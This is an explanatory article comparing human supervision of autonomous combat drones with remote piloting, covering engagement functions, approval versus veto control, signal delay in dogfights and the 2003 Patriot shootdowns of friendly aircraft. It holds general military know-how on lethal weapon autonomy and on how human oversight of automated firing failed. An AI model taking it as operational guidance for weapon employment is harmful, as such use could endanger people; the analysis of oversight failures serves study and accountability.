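# Autonomous air-combat drones: human-on-the-loop control compared with remote piloting

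## The decisions in an air-combat engagement and who can make them

An autonomous air-combat drone is an armed, uncrewed aircraft whose software flies and manoeuvres it while people set its mission, give it broad orders and supervise it. A remotely piloted aircraft such as the American MQ-9 Reaper also has nobody on board, but a crew elsewhere flies it and fires its weapons over a data link. The main American autonomous types are the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), jets that the US Air Force is buying to fight alongside its crewed fighters. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A. By November 2026 each type had launched a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

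In a typical Reaper attack, a pilot and a sensor operator sit in a ground station, often thousands of kilometres from the aircraft. They watch the video from its camera, identify the object on the screen, bring the aircraft into position and arm a missile. The pilot fires. If the missile is laser-guided, the sensor operator keeps a laser on the target until impact.

In a February 2026 flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California, the pilot of an F-22 fighter sent orders to an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet that stands in for a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) in tests. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026), the pilot could tell the aircraft to adjust its waypoints, carry out tactical manoeuvres, fly a combat air patrol (guarding a stretch of sky) and engage an airborne threat. The engagement was simulated (Military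 Times, 2026). Software on the MQ-20 worked out how to follow each order while the pilot flew the F-22.

People often call this second arrangement "human on the loop", meaning that a person supervises and can step in. But an attack involves several decisions, and the same person may only supervise one of them and have to make another, so a single label for the whole aircraft doesn't show who makes each decision.

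### The functions of an engagement

An engagement, meaning one attack from first detection to result, breaks down into nine functions:

1. **Search:** pointing sensors at a region to find objects in it.
2. **Track:** following one object over time to establish its position, course and speed.
3. **Identify:** working out what the object is and whether it is hostile.
4. **Select the target:** deciding that this particular object is to be attacked.
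5. **Manoeuvre:** flying to a position from which a shot can succeed.
6. **Prepare the weapon:** choosing a missile, passing it the target's data and readying it for launch.
7. **Release the weapon:** launching or dropping it from the aircraft.
8. **Guide the weapon:** steering it to the target.
9. **Assess the result:** finding out whether it hit and whether to attack again.

These decisions do not follow a strict order, since an aircraft manoeuvres throughout and a crew may go back to check an identification. The two that people most often confuse are identification and target selection. A pilot can identify a bomber as hostile but not attack it, because the rules of engagement (the orders on when force is allowed) forbid the shot or because another aircraft is a higher priority.

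Machines have handled one of the nine functions for decades, even in crewed fighters. The AIM-120 AMRAAM, the missile that both CCA types launched in 2026, entered service in 1991. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a discussion card for British defence project teams made with the government laboratory Dstl, describes a shot with it. The pilot finds a radar track, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and calculates its own intercept. CCAs add software for the functions that come before the launch.

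### In, on and out of the loop

The usual definitions go back to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which sorted whole robotic weapons into three categories. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only with a human command. On-the-loop weapons do so under an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons do so without any human input. The same idea works better for one function at a time:

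- A human is **in the loop** if the function does not proceed until a person acts.
- A human is **on the loop** if the function proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- A human is **out of the loop** if the function proceeds with no person able to step in.

Describing the YFQ-44A's first missile shot, in July 2026, requires all three terms. According to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*, Anduril's onboard software found the target, locked on and computed an intercept course. A supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer released the missile. The supervisor was in the loop for the release, and on the loop for search, tracking and manoeuvre if one accepts the Air Force's general assurance that an operator keeps command of the aircraft at all times. Once an AIM-120 is guiding itself on its own radar, nobody is in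 or on the loop for its guidance. Identification was hardly an issue in this test, because the target was digital and the testers had told the software what it was.

The July shot would get a different label under other definitions. The British card uses "in the loop" only for systems that require human input at every stage, which would exclude the shot because software went through several stages without that input. The shot would count as "in the loop" under the Human Rights Watch definition, because the aircraft needed a human command before it used force.

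In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, sees this as a reason to abandon the loop vocabulary. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control. A driver is in the loop if the loop includes steering and switching the system on and off, but on the loop if it covers only managing speed and distance. CCAs raise the same difficulty. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in 2022 that the pilot of the crewed aircraft would be "calling plays" for the uncrewed ones. DiNapoli finds it tempting to describe that pilot as on the loop, but notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, classes a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

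Considering each function separately resolves most of that puzzle. A pilot who calls a play is in the loop for starting the task, and on the loop for the flying that follows if the link holds and the pilot can follow events. The pilot is in the loop for weapon release only if the aircraft needs the pilot's approval to fire.

DiNapoli also objects that the labels set no minimum quality for what the person does, a problem that finer labels do not solve. Someone who presses a "fire" button every time a red light comes on is as fully in the loop as someone who weighs the evidence. DiNapoli would replace the loop with a standard of "meaningful human control" over the whole system of people and machines. Human Rights Watch had already made an exception for a version of this problem in 2012, classing an on-the-loop weapon as "fully autonomous" if supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively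 out of the loop. The function labels are still useful for describing who *can* act, but they do not show how well that person does so.

### Approval and veto

A person can control weapon release by approving it beforehand or by vetoing a release already under way. If the person does nothing, the weapon is not released when approval is required, but it is released when the person has only a veto.

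If the operator doesn't respond, the aircraft holds its missile under an approval rule but launches it under a veto rule. The operator may have decided not to respond, or may be distracted, unsure, or unaware that a launch was coming. The link may also have failed. Lost link, meaning that the aircraft can no longer exchange data with its operator, blocks any shot that still needs approval. Under a veto rule, the aircraft can still fire and the operator can't stop it, unless the designers have programmed it to hold fire when contact drops. Even with a working link, a veto has to arrive in the possibly short interval between the start of the firing sequence and the launch.

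The main argument for supervising drones rather than controlling them step by step is speed. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US-Canadian air defence command NORAD, who told senators in 2020 that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop so that it could act at "the speed of relevance". He added that, for ethical reasons, people would still have to make some decisions. That would allow a drone to fly under supervision while a person approves each shot.

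The remote-piloting column below assumes a Reaper-style attack with a laser-guided missile, and the other two assume a missile that guides itself. For CCAs, the veto column is hypothetical because the Air Force promises that a human will decide every weapon release.

| Function | Remote piloting | Supervised flight with human approval of each shot | Supervised firing with only a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
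| Search | In: the crew points the sensors | On: software searches where people have sent it | On: software searches where people have sent it |
| Track | In or on: the crew follows the object by hand or switches on an automatic tracker | On: software keeps the track | On: software keeps the track |
| Identify | In: the crew judges what the object is | In or on: in if a person must confirm the identification, otherwise on | On: the software's identification stands unless a person objects |
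| Select the target | In: people choose it | In: software may propose a target, but a person must accept it | On: software chooses, and a person can cancel |
| Manoeuvre | In: the pilot directs the flight, with help from an autopilot | On: software flies, and a person can redirect it | On: software flies, and a person can redirect it |
| Prepare the weapon | In: the crew arms it | On: software readies it | On: software readies it |
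| Release the weapon | In: the pilot fires | In: a person approves, then software launches | On: software launches unless a person stops it |
| Guide the weapon | In: the sensor operator holds the laser on the target | Out: the missile steers itself | Out: the missile steers itself |
| Assess the result | In: the crew studies the video | On: software reports, and a second shot needs a new approval | On: software may attack again unless a person stops it |

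Remote piloting and supervised flight differ in almost every row of the table. Approval and veto differ in far fewer rows, mainly target selection and weapon release, and an observer watching the aircraft could not tell which was in use. The same jet could operate either way, depending on whether its firing sequence waits for the operator's signal or continues unless the operator stops it.

### Control before, during and after the flight

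People exercise much of their control before take-off. They program the mission, draw geographic limits, specify which kinds of target are permitted and turn the rules of engagement into settings that software can apply. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Makes Another Autonomous Aerial Intercept in Company-Funded Demo with MQ-20 Avenger* (2026) describes a January flight that relied heavily on such preparation. The team planned the mission on a computer interface and loaded it onto the aircraft, and operators assigned "keep-in" and "keep-out" zones. In the air, the team checked the handover between flight autonomy, the software that keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy, the software that turns a tactical order into manoeuvres, sensor use and weapon preparation. The MQ-20 then used an infrared sensor to measure the range to a crewed aircraft playing the enemy, established a track,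 calculated an intercept and simulated a shot, all "without human intervention".

People had decided where the MQ-20 could fly, and software chose when to take the simulated shot. It is unclear from the company's account whether anyone could have called off the shot, which is the difference between a human on the loop and a human out of the loop. The account also comes from the aircraft's manufacturer, which paid for the demonstration.

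Limits set in advance cover only what the planners foresaw. According to Anews, the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Tight limits reduce that uncertainty. For example, the operator can predict a strike much better if the weapon may attack only for ten minutes in a small zone closed to civil traffic than if it may attack across a whole region for a whole day.

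During the flight, people can start a task, redirect the aircraft, approve or veto a shot, and stop the mission. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in this way in October 2026, giving what the Air Force called high-level tactical directives. The onboard software "interpreted and executed" them, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). Broad orders need interpreting because they leave gaps that the software has to fill. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Airforce Technology) reports that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the simulated combat tasks, so it is hard to tell from outside how large the gaps were in this case.

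After the flight, people can review what the sensors recorded, what the operator approved and what the weapon hit. They can use the findings to change the software, the limits and the training before the next attack, and to decide who is responsible for a mistake. DiNapoli gives a naval example of how such a review can go wrong. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew in its report, but the US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Reviewers of a drone attack could make the same mistake by examining only the operator and ignoring those who designed the display and set the limits.

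### What "minimal human input" can mean

A claim that a drone "selects and launches weapons with minimal human input" can describe two very different aircraft, since both need little human input. On one, a person approves an attack on a particular target, and software then chooses a missile, passes it the target data and launches it at the right moment. On the other, software decides to fire. The word "selects" adds to the confusion, because selecting a weapon means choosing which missile to use, while selecting a target means choosing what to destroy. The legal definitions in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, depend on the selection of targets, not weapons.

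The Air Force's announcement of the July shot, reprinted in EIN Presswire's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons". It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that they can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the sequence starts only after a person has approved the shot, which is how New Atlas describes the test.

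"Parameters" could mean one specific target to attack now, or any hostile aircraft in a zone for the next twenty minutes. In the first case, the pilot approves a shot. In the second, the pilot permits attacks on aircraft that nobody has yet seen, and the software selects the targets. A human order comes before the launch in both cases, so a useful test is whether the person who gave it knew which object the missile would be fired at. In July the fire order came after the software had locked on, so the supervisor had a specific target to approve.

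## Remote piloting, from the Predator to the Reaper

The Reaper's control system comes from its smaller predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator, which began flying over Bosnia in 1995 as an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft. Over Serbia in 1999, Predator crews sometimes found tanks and troop formations that moved before crewed aircraft could arrive and strike. Haulman (2003), in *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Combat, 1991-2003*, gives this lag as a reason the Air Force armed the Predator. The Air Force test-fired Hellfire missiles from it in 2001, and by the end of 2002 Predators had fired about 40 of them in Afghanistan. One crew could now find and attack a target without calling in another aircraft. The Reaper, which flies faster and carries more weapons, followed in 2006, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

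### Two crews and two radio links

A crew near the runway launches and lands the aircraft, and a second crew, usually in the United States, flies the mission in between. The Air Force calls this "remote split operations". McCann's *It takes a team to fly a Predator* describes a launch-and-recovery unit in Southwest Asia during the campaign against Islamic State. Its pilot and sensor operator first look over the aircraft and its maintenance forms on the flight line, then go to the ground control station, which serves as the cockpit. The pilot checks the engine readings and the data links, while the sensor operator checks the camera turret and works through the checklists. They take off, hand the aircraft over to the crew in the United States and take control again near the base for the landing.

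The launch crew's radio needs a direct line of sight to the aircraft and reaches about 170 miles, according to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*. The crew in the United States sends its commands over ground networks and then through a satellite to the aircraft, and the video and flight data return by the same route.

That long route delays the signal, which is why the launch crew has to be near the runway. A pilot told McCann that the delay was "not optimal" for take-offs and landings, and that the light aircraft was hard to steady in a crosswind. The delay makes this harder because the pilot reacts late to each gust. The arrangement also means that fewer people have to deploy abroad, because crews do most of the flying from home, an advantage that the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet stresses.

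Software has since taken over the quick corrections that made the nearby crew necessary. General Atomics designed a later version, the MQ-9B, to take off and land automatically. AIN (2018), an aviation news service, reports that a crew in California used only the satellite link to taxi one in Arizona, about 300 miles away, and start six automatic take-offs and landings. At the time, crews still launched and recovered the Air Force's MQ-9A by hand. The Air Force has since landed a Reaper under satellite control, according to The National Interest's *Revolutionary Leap*.

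### What the pilot leaves to the autopilot

Between take-off and landing, the autopilot can keep the aircraft at a set heading, height and speed, and can fly it along a series of waypoints or around an orbit, so the pilot doesn't have to steer by hand all the time. The pilot changes those settings when the mission requires it, and can take over manually. This matters on flights that last more than a day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* gives the standard aircraft an endurance of 27 hours.

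The Reaper has some flight autonomy, but its autopilot only follows a path that a person has chosen. If the crew wants to look behind a building or line up a shot, the pilot has to work out where the aircraft should go. In the February 2026 test with the F-22, by contrast, the F-22 pilot could order the MQ-20 to engage a threat, and the MQ-20's software worked out the path.

### From identification to impact

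Clausen's *MQ-1 airstrike stops car bomb* is an Air Force account of a Predator attack in Iraq. The crew began its shift by asking friendly forces on the ground where they were, and scanned the town. A vehicle at the corner of the screen was heading towards those forces. The crew took its armour plating, covered wheels and protected windscreen as signs of a car bomb. They warned the troops, and in less than two minutes coordinated the attack and decided to fire a Hellfire.

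Clausen records five calls in the ground station: "Cleared hot", "Lasing target", "Rifle", "25 seconds" and "Splash". He does not say who made each call, but they fit the usual division of work, in which the pilot fires and the sensor operator handles the laser. "Cleared hot" is permission to release a weapon. When friendly troops are close by, it normally comes from a controller responsible for air strikes in their area. "Lasing target" means the laser is on the vehicle, so the missile can home in on the reflected light. "Rifle" is the code word for launching an air-to-ground missile, "25 seconds" is its flight time, and "Splash" marks the impact.

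The crew judged the vehicle to be hostile from its appearance and behaviour, with information from the troops. Releasing the missile required both a clearance and a trigger pull. After launch, the sensor operator could still have steered the missile away, within limits, by moving the laser. People lose this kind of control with a missile that guides itself, such as the AIM-120.

People outside the ground station can also take part in the decision, because they can watch the same video. Haulman describes how a commander in Italy in 1999 watched drone footage and refused NATO pilots permission to attack targets they had found. He wanted to limit civilian casualties, since what looked like an armoured column from high up might be a convoy of refugees. However, some targets had gone by the time a slow drone arrived to check them.

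### The Predator and the Reaper in air combat

General Atomics did not design the Predator or the Reaper to fight other aircraft, but Predator crews encountered fighters early on. In 2000, a MiG-21 took off from an airfield near a Predator that was watching Tarnak Farms in Afghanistan. The Predator's pilot, Scott Swanson, recalled that he and his sensor operator twisted in their seats as they evaded the jet, according to Task & Purpose's *First Armed Predator Pilot Speaks Out*.

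Iraqi fighters also chased Predators over the no-fly zone in southern Iraq, and the Air Force fitted some of the drones with two heat-seeking Stinger missiles. On 23 December 2002, a Predator crew turned towards a MiG-25 instead of fleeing. CBS News' *Iraqi Jet, U.S. Spy-Plane Dogfight* describes the video from the drone's camera, in which the MiG appears as a white blip. The MiG's pilot fires, the Predator's crew fires back, and the trails of the two missiles pass each other. The American missile falls short, and the Iraqi one closes on the Predator.

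According to The War Zone, a defence news site, the Stinger is thought to have missed because the hot exhaust of the Iraqi missile drew it off course. The MiG was apparently too far away for the Stinger to lock on to its heat, so the crew fired when the Iraqi missile was already on its way. If this is right, a pilot sitting in the Predator with the same Stinger would have had the same problem.

American officials were less certain on the day. *Iraqi Plane Shoots Down American Predator Unmanned Aircraft* (Rhem, 2002) quotes Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld as saying they did not know "for sure" that the Iraqis had shot it down. General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "a lucky shot". Iraq credited its ground defences, according to Fox News (2015), but the video that CBS News obtained supports the American version.

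The Reaper did better in tests. In November 2017 a crew fired a heat-seeking missile at a manoeuvring target drone and hit it directly. Colonel Julian Cheater, who commanded the Reaper wing at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, disclosed the shot to Pawlyk, who reported it in *MQ-9 Gets First Air-to-Air Kill in Training Exercise, Air Force Official Says* (2018).

In a second test, in September 2020, a data network sent the crew information about where to look, according to Bray's *ABMS Onramp 2 sees second MQ-9 AIM-9X shot*. The crew found and tracked a BQM-167 drone standing in for a cruise missile, manoeuvred into position and hit it with an AIM-9X. The people in the ground station had the same jobs as in a ground attack, except that they had outside help with the search and nobody had to hold a laser on the target.

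The AIM-9X also reduces how much flying the crew has to do, because the missile can make the hard turn that the Reaper can't. The version in the 2020 test can attack targets well to the side of the aircraft's nose and lock on after launch, according to The War Zone's *MQ-9 Reaper, Howitzer, Rocket Toting F-16 All Shoot Down Mock Cruise Missiles*. Both tests used target drones, though, and neither was trying to shoot down the Reaper.

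### Signal delay in a dogfight

A remote pilot sees video that is already old, and the pilot's corrections take more time to reach the aircraft. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022) puts the delay over a satellite link at 0.25 to 1.0 seconds each way, or 0.5 to 2.0 seconds for the round trip. The range comes from a 2005 report by the Dutch research organisation TNO, so newer links may have shorter delays. SatNews (2009) reported 2 seconds for the drones of its time, which fits the upper end of the round-trip range.

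Suppose that the round trip takes 1.5 seconds and that the opponent flies at 250 metres per second while turning at 15 degrees per second. Between the moment that the camera records the opponent and the moment that the pilot's response takes effect:

- Change of heading = 15 degrees per second × 1.5 seconds = 22.5 degrees
- Distance flown = 250 metres per second × 1.5 seconds = 375 metres

The pilot's own reaction time adds to this delay. A computer could compensate for the delay by drawing the opponent further ahead on the screen. If it assumed straight flight, the position would still be off by about 73 metres and the heading by 22.5 degrees. It could assume a steady turn instead, but the opponent can reverse the turn at any moment.

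Thirtyacre tested how much such delays matter in close combat, or combat within visual range, at a few kilometres or less. He put 29 experienced fighter pilots in a virtual-reality simulator for 348 one-on-one fights against a computer opponent. Each pilot fought twice at each of six round-trip delays, from zero to 1.25 seconds, once from a fast start and once from a slow one. The score measured position, from 1 for being directly behind the opponent and pointing at it to −1 for being directly in front of it.

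A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and many pilots did not notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the average score fell by 0.41 in the fast fights and 0.47 in the slow ones. Pilots rolled too far or not far enough, and at delays of 0.75 seconds or more they also had trouble controlling their speed. In preliminary trials with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, they had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and often hit the ground.

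Some pilots did well despite the delay. One averaged a score of 0.67 with a delay of 1.25 seconds, and in the fast fights a delay of 0.5 seconds did not lower scores significantly. But Thirtyacre gave the pilots a better aircraft than their opponent's. Their aircraft pulled up to 11 g, a load that would be dangerous for a pilot on board, while the opponent's reached 7.3 g. He argues that in an even match, the drop in score at 1.25 seconds would probably mean losing the fight. The experiment also left out sensors and missiles, so it measured how well a pilot can get behind an opponent and stay there, which matters less with a missile that can turn sharply after launch.

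The longest satellite delays rule out close manoeuvring by hand, while the shortest are a handicap that a better aircraft may partly offset. The Reaper cruises at only about 230 miles per hour, too slow to win a turning fight whatever the delay. For a future remotely piloted fighter, Thirtyacre suggests letting software control the speed and showing the pilot a prediction of where the aircraft will point. Both ideas move the fastest corrections from the pilot to a computer.

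Delay does much less harm beyond visual range, where aircraft fight with radar and long-range missiles, usually at tens of kilometres. An opponent that crosses the pilot's view at 250 metres per second moves the same 375 metres in 1.5 seconds, but this changes its bearing by less than half a degree at 50 kilometres, compared with about 21 degrees at 1 kilometre. A missile that averages 1,000 metres per second would take 50 seconds to fly 50 kilometres, and it can correct its course on the way. A person thousands of kilometres away can therefore decide whether to fire, if the link works and there is enough time to judge the shot.

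### Links, crews and losses

Weather, electronic faults and enemy jamming can break the link. Haulman reports that in September 2002 a Predator flew into a cloud and lost contact. Its pilot restored communication twice, but the aircraft did not respond to commands and never came back. Aircraft now follow pre-set instructions when they lose contact, which makes losing the aircraft less likely but doesn't let the crew continue an attack. The link also carries a lot of data. Baghal, in a US Air Force staff college paper, describes the Predator and Reaper as major users of satellite capacity, because both the control signals and the constant video depend on it.

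Remote piloting keeps pilots out of danger but saves little labour. In 2009 each patrol, meaning one drone in the air, needed a three-person team in the United States and a landing crew abroad, according to SatNews. The Air Force wanted to go from 34 patrols to 50, which would require 150 people at the controls at any one time. With eight-hour shifts, that would mean 450 people a day, before counting landing crews, days off and training. Maintenance requires still more people. At Balad in Iraq, 64 American and British airmen maintained the Predators, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Behind the Scenes With Predator*. A more autonomous drone would need maintainers too, so any saving would come mainly from the crews that fly it.

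Slow drones are also easy to shoot down. The US military had lost at least 45 Reapers in the Iran war by August, according to a Washington Post report cited in *US military loses roughly 25% of Reaper drone fleet in Iran war* (Turan, 2026). Before the war, the Air Force had about 165 and the Marine Corps 20. An earlier count, in Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet*, listed 16 lost over Iran, 7 shot down by the Houthis in Yemen in spring 2025 and 12 lost in accidents since 2021. In October the Congressional Research Service put all US aircraft destroyed or damaged in the Iran war at 81 (Lendon, 2026, *US has lost or sustained damage to 81 aircraft*). Reapers would make up more than half of these if both counts are right, though they may not cover the same period or kinds of loss.

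Remote control only partly explains the losses. Turan attributes the Reaper's vulnerability to its low speed and frequent low flying, which better software would not change. An official said that some of the 45 crashed after their operators lost contact, but did not say how many. Commanders also send drones to places where they would not risk a crewed aircraft, as Haulman observed in 2003, so high losses partly reflect more dangerous missions. The losses have left the Air Force short of aircraft. Stassis (2026) reports in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest* that the Air Force had planned to retire the Reaper, but Congress is now considering legislation to stop this.

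## Automatic air defences under supervision and early unmanned fighters, 1980s to 2005

The US Army and Navy had air defences that could fire by themselves about twenty years before the Air Force armed the Predator. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship at close range, Aegis links the radars, computers and missiles of a cruiser or destroyer, and Patriot is an Army missile battery on trucks. All three entered service between 1980 and 1984. Each has an automatic mode in which it fires unless a person stops it, so in that mode its operators are on the loop for weapon release.

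### How the automatic modes work

The Patriot air defence system can either wait for an operator to approve each engagement or engage automatically unless an operator vetoes it. Hawley (2017), who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, much of that time as an Army engineering psychologist, describes the two modes in *Patriot Wars*. Both use the same radar and missiles, and operators change modes with a switch.

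| System and mode | What people set beforehand | What the machine does | How a person controls the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Criteria for classifying objects, codes for recognising friendly aircraft, and whether launchers are on standby or ready | Detects, tracks and classifies objects, and helps the crew with the engagement | Approval: nothing launches until an operator authorises it. The operator can also abort the missile in flight |
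| Patriot, automatic | The same | Also launches | Veto: an operator can halt the engagement or abort the missile in flight |
| Aegis, most automatic mode | Rules that describe a threat, for example by speed, height, distance and course | Compares tracks with the rules, assigns a weapon and fires at those that match | Veto: the crew can cancel the engagement or block firing with a switch |
| Phalanx, automatic | When the gun may fire by itself, and limits such as a target's speed | Searches, tracks, fires and corrects its aim | Veto: the crew can order it to hold fire |

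Aegis and Phalanx also have modes in which a person must approve the shot. The case for the automatic modes is that there is little time to react. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 2 kilometres to a ship in less than seven seconds. Phalanx selects targets by their movement, such as whether an object is approaching fast enough and could still hit the ship. It does not check whether the object is friendly.

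An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and radar tracks are harder to interpret. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the software too "brittle" for use against aircraft because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army therefore initially told crews not to use the automatic mode.

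That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because they had too little time to work through each engagement with Iraqi Scud missiles by hand. Hawley argues that the Army came out of the war overconfident, and then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

The war had also shown that a supervisor's power to stop a wrong shot is no help when the machine misses a real threat. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how a timing error built up in the computer of a Patriot battery that had run for too long without a restart. The battery failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers.

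### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

Shortly before three in the morning, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when the computer of an American Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew checked for a reply from the aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment, which automatically answers a coded radio signal. They received no reply and launched a missile, which killed the pilot and the navigator.

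The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, traces the error to several causes that came together:

- **Classification:** The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of only those that Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's normal descent matched them.
- **Identification:** The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send the encrypted IFF signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used.
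- **Communications:** The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft.
- **Training:** The Army had taught the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised recognising general threats, but not false alarms.

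The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew thought a missile was coming at them, so waiting would have looked dangerous, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

The British summary calls the battery "autonomous" because it had no link with headquarters, and does not state whether it was in automatic mode. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on that mode for both of the 2003 shootdowns, while the British account says the crew launched the missile. The crew either approved the attack, if the battery was in semi-automatic mode, or did not veto it, if the battery was in automatic mode. In both cases they would have had the same minute to decide and the same wrong symbol on the screen.

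### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In effect, operators now had to approve a shot, whereas before the system would fire unless they vetoed it.

Ten days after the Tornado, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from a mission near Karbala. Two Patriot batteries and their command centre misidentified his aircraft as an Iraqi ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official finding that each detection made the operators more confident in the others.

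The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. Ding explains that when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". Another radar could therefore make the error worse instead of revealing it.

According to Hawley, the officer directing the engagement then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The missile had its own seeker, which switched on near the predicted intercept point. No ballistic missile was there, but the F/A-18 was close by, and the missile hit it and killed White.

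The official summary, as the Washington Post reported it, states simply that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version explains how an order to get ready could have led to a launch. If he is right, a person did act before the launch, but without knowing that he was approving a shot. In his account, the standby arrangement failed because the same command both prepared the launchers and let them fire.

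*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives a similar account of the order, based on unnamed sources. Riggs, a television reporter, had been with the battalion before the shootdown and had seen false missiles appear on its screens. In one case, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told the television crew that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. False tracks had also appeared at a battery in Jordan before the invasion, but an internal Army review found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

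Riggs also describes two occasions when people prevented a mistake. White had been flying with another F/A-18, which then appeared as a missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles further south. Officers there had orders to launch, but they had more time to examine the flight data and held fire. The next day, 15 missiles appeared at once on the screens of the battery that had shot down White, which had lost contact with its command centre. The battery was allowed to fire, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

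These stories are hard to check because none of the battalion's data recorders were working. If they are accurate, supervision can work when operators have time and a reason to doubt the screen. White's battery could have called up a display showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone had looked at it.

### Automation bias and the inquiries

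Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists have studied it in experiments, and the Patriot cases show how an organisation can encourage it. The Army had trained its operators to trust the software, so a crew that accepted a wrong classification was following its training.

Automation bias explains only part of what happened. The crew that shot down the Tornado did check IFF, and the missing reply seemed to confirm the mistaken identification. A more sceptical crew would still have had little other information and about a minute to use it.

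The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. However, the panel also found that IFF worked very badly, that air-defence units shared too little information, and that Patriot's "largely automatic" way of operating did not suit the war. That way of operating was designed for heavy missile attacks, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days.

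At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms. Suppose that the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile:

- False missiles = 41,000 ÷ 10,000 = about 4
- Real missiles = 9
- Share of alarms that are false = 4 ÷ 13 = about 31%

If the software made one mistake in every 1,000 sorties, it would report 41 false missiles, and 82% of its alarms would be false. An operator told that the software is right 99.9% of the time could easily conclude that almost every alarm is real. The panel recommended more operator control over major actions, better IFF, and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

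After White's death, while the war was still going on, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, went further and withdrew even the batteries' authority to fire in self-defence. It required its own specific approval for each shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile would often arrive before the approval did. No more ballistic missiles came, so the new rule was not tested during the war.

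Hawley later led the Army's research into the shootdowns. They did not surprise him, because he had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. A general had asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at this kind of monitoring. They lose concentration during the quiet periods and need time to understand the situation when something happens. He argues that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one in practice, even if somebody is at the controls.

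He would keep automatic firing, because a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who tried to approve each shot. Supervisors who trust the system too little can also be dangerous. He wants crews who know from experience when the software goes wrong. By 2017 the Army had added false tracks to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. It had not made the training much longer, though, and similar errors still occurred in tests.

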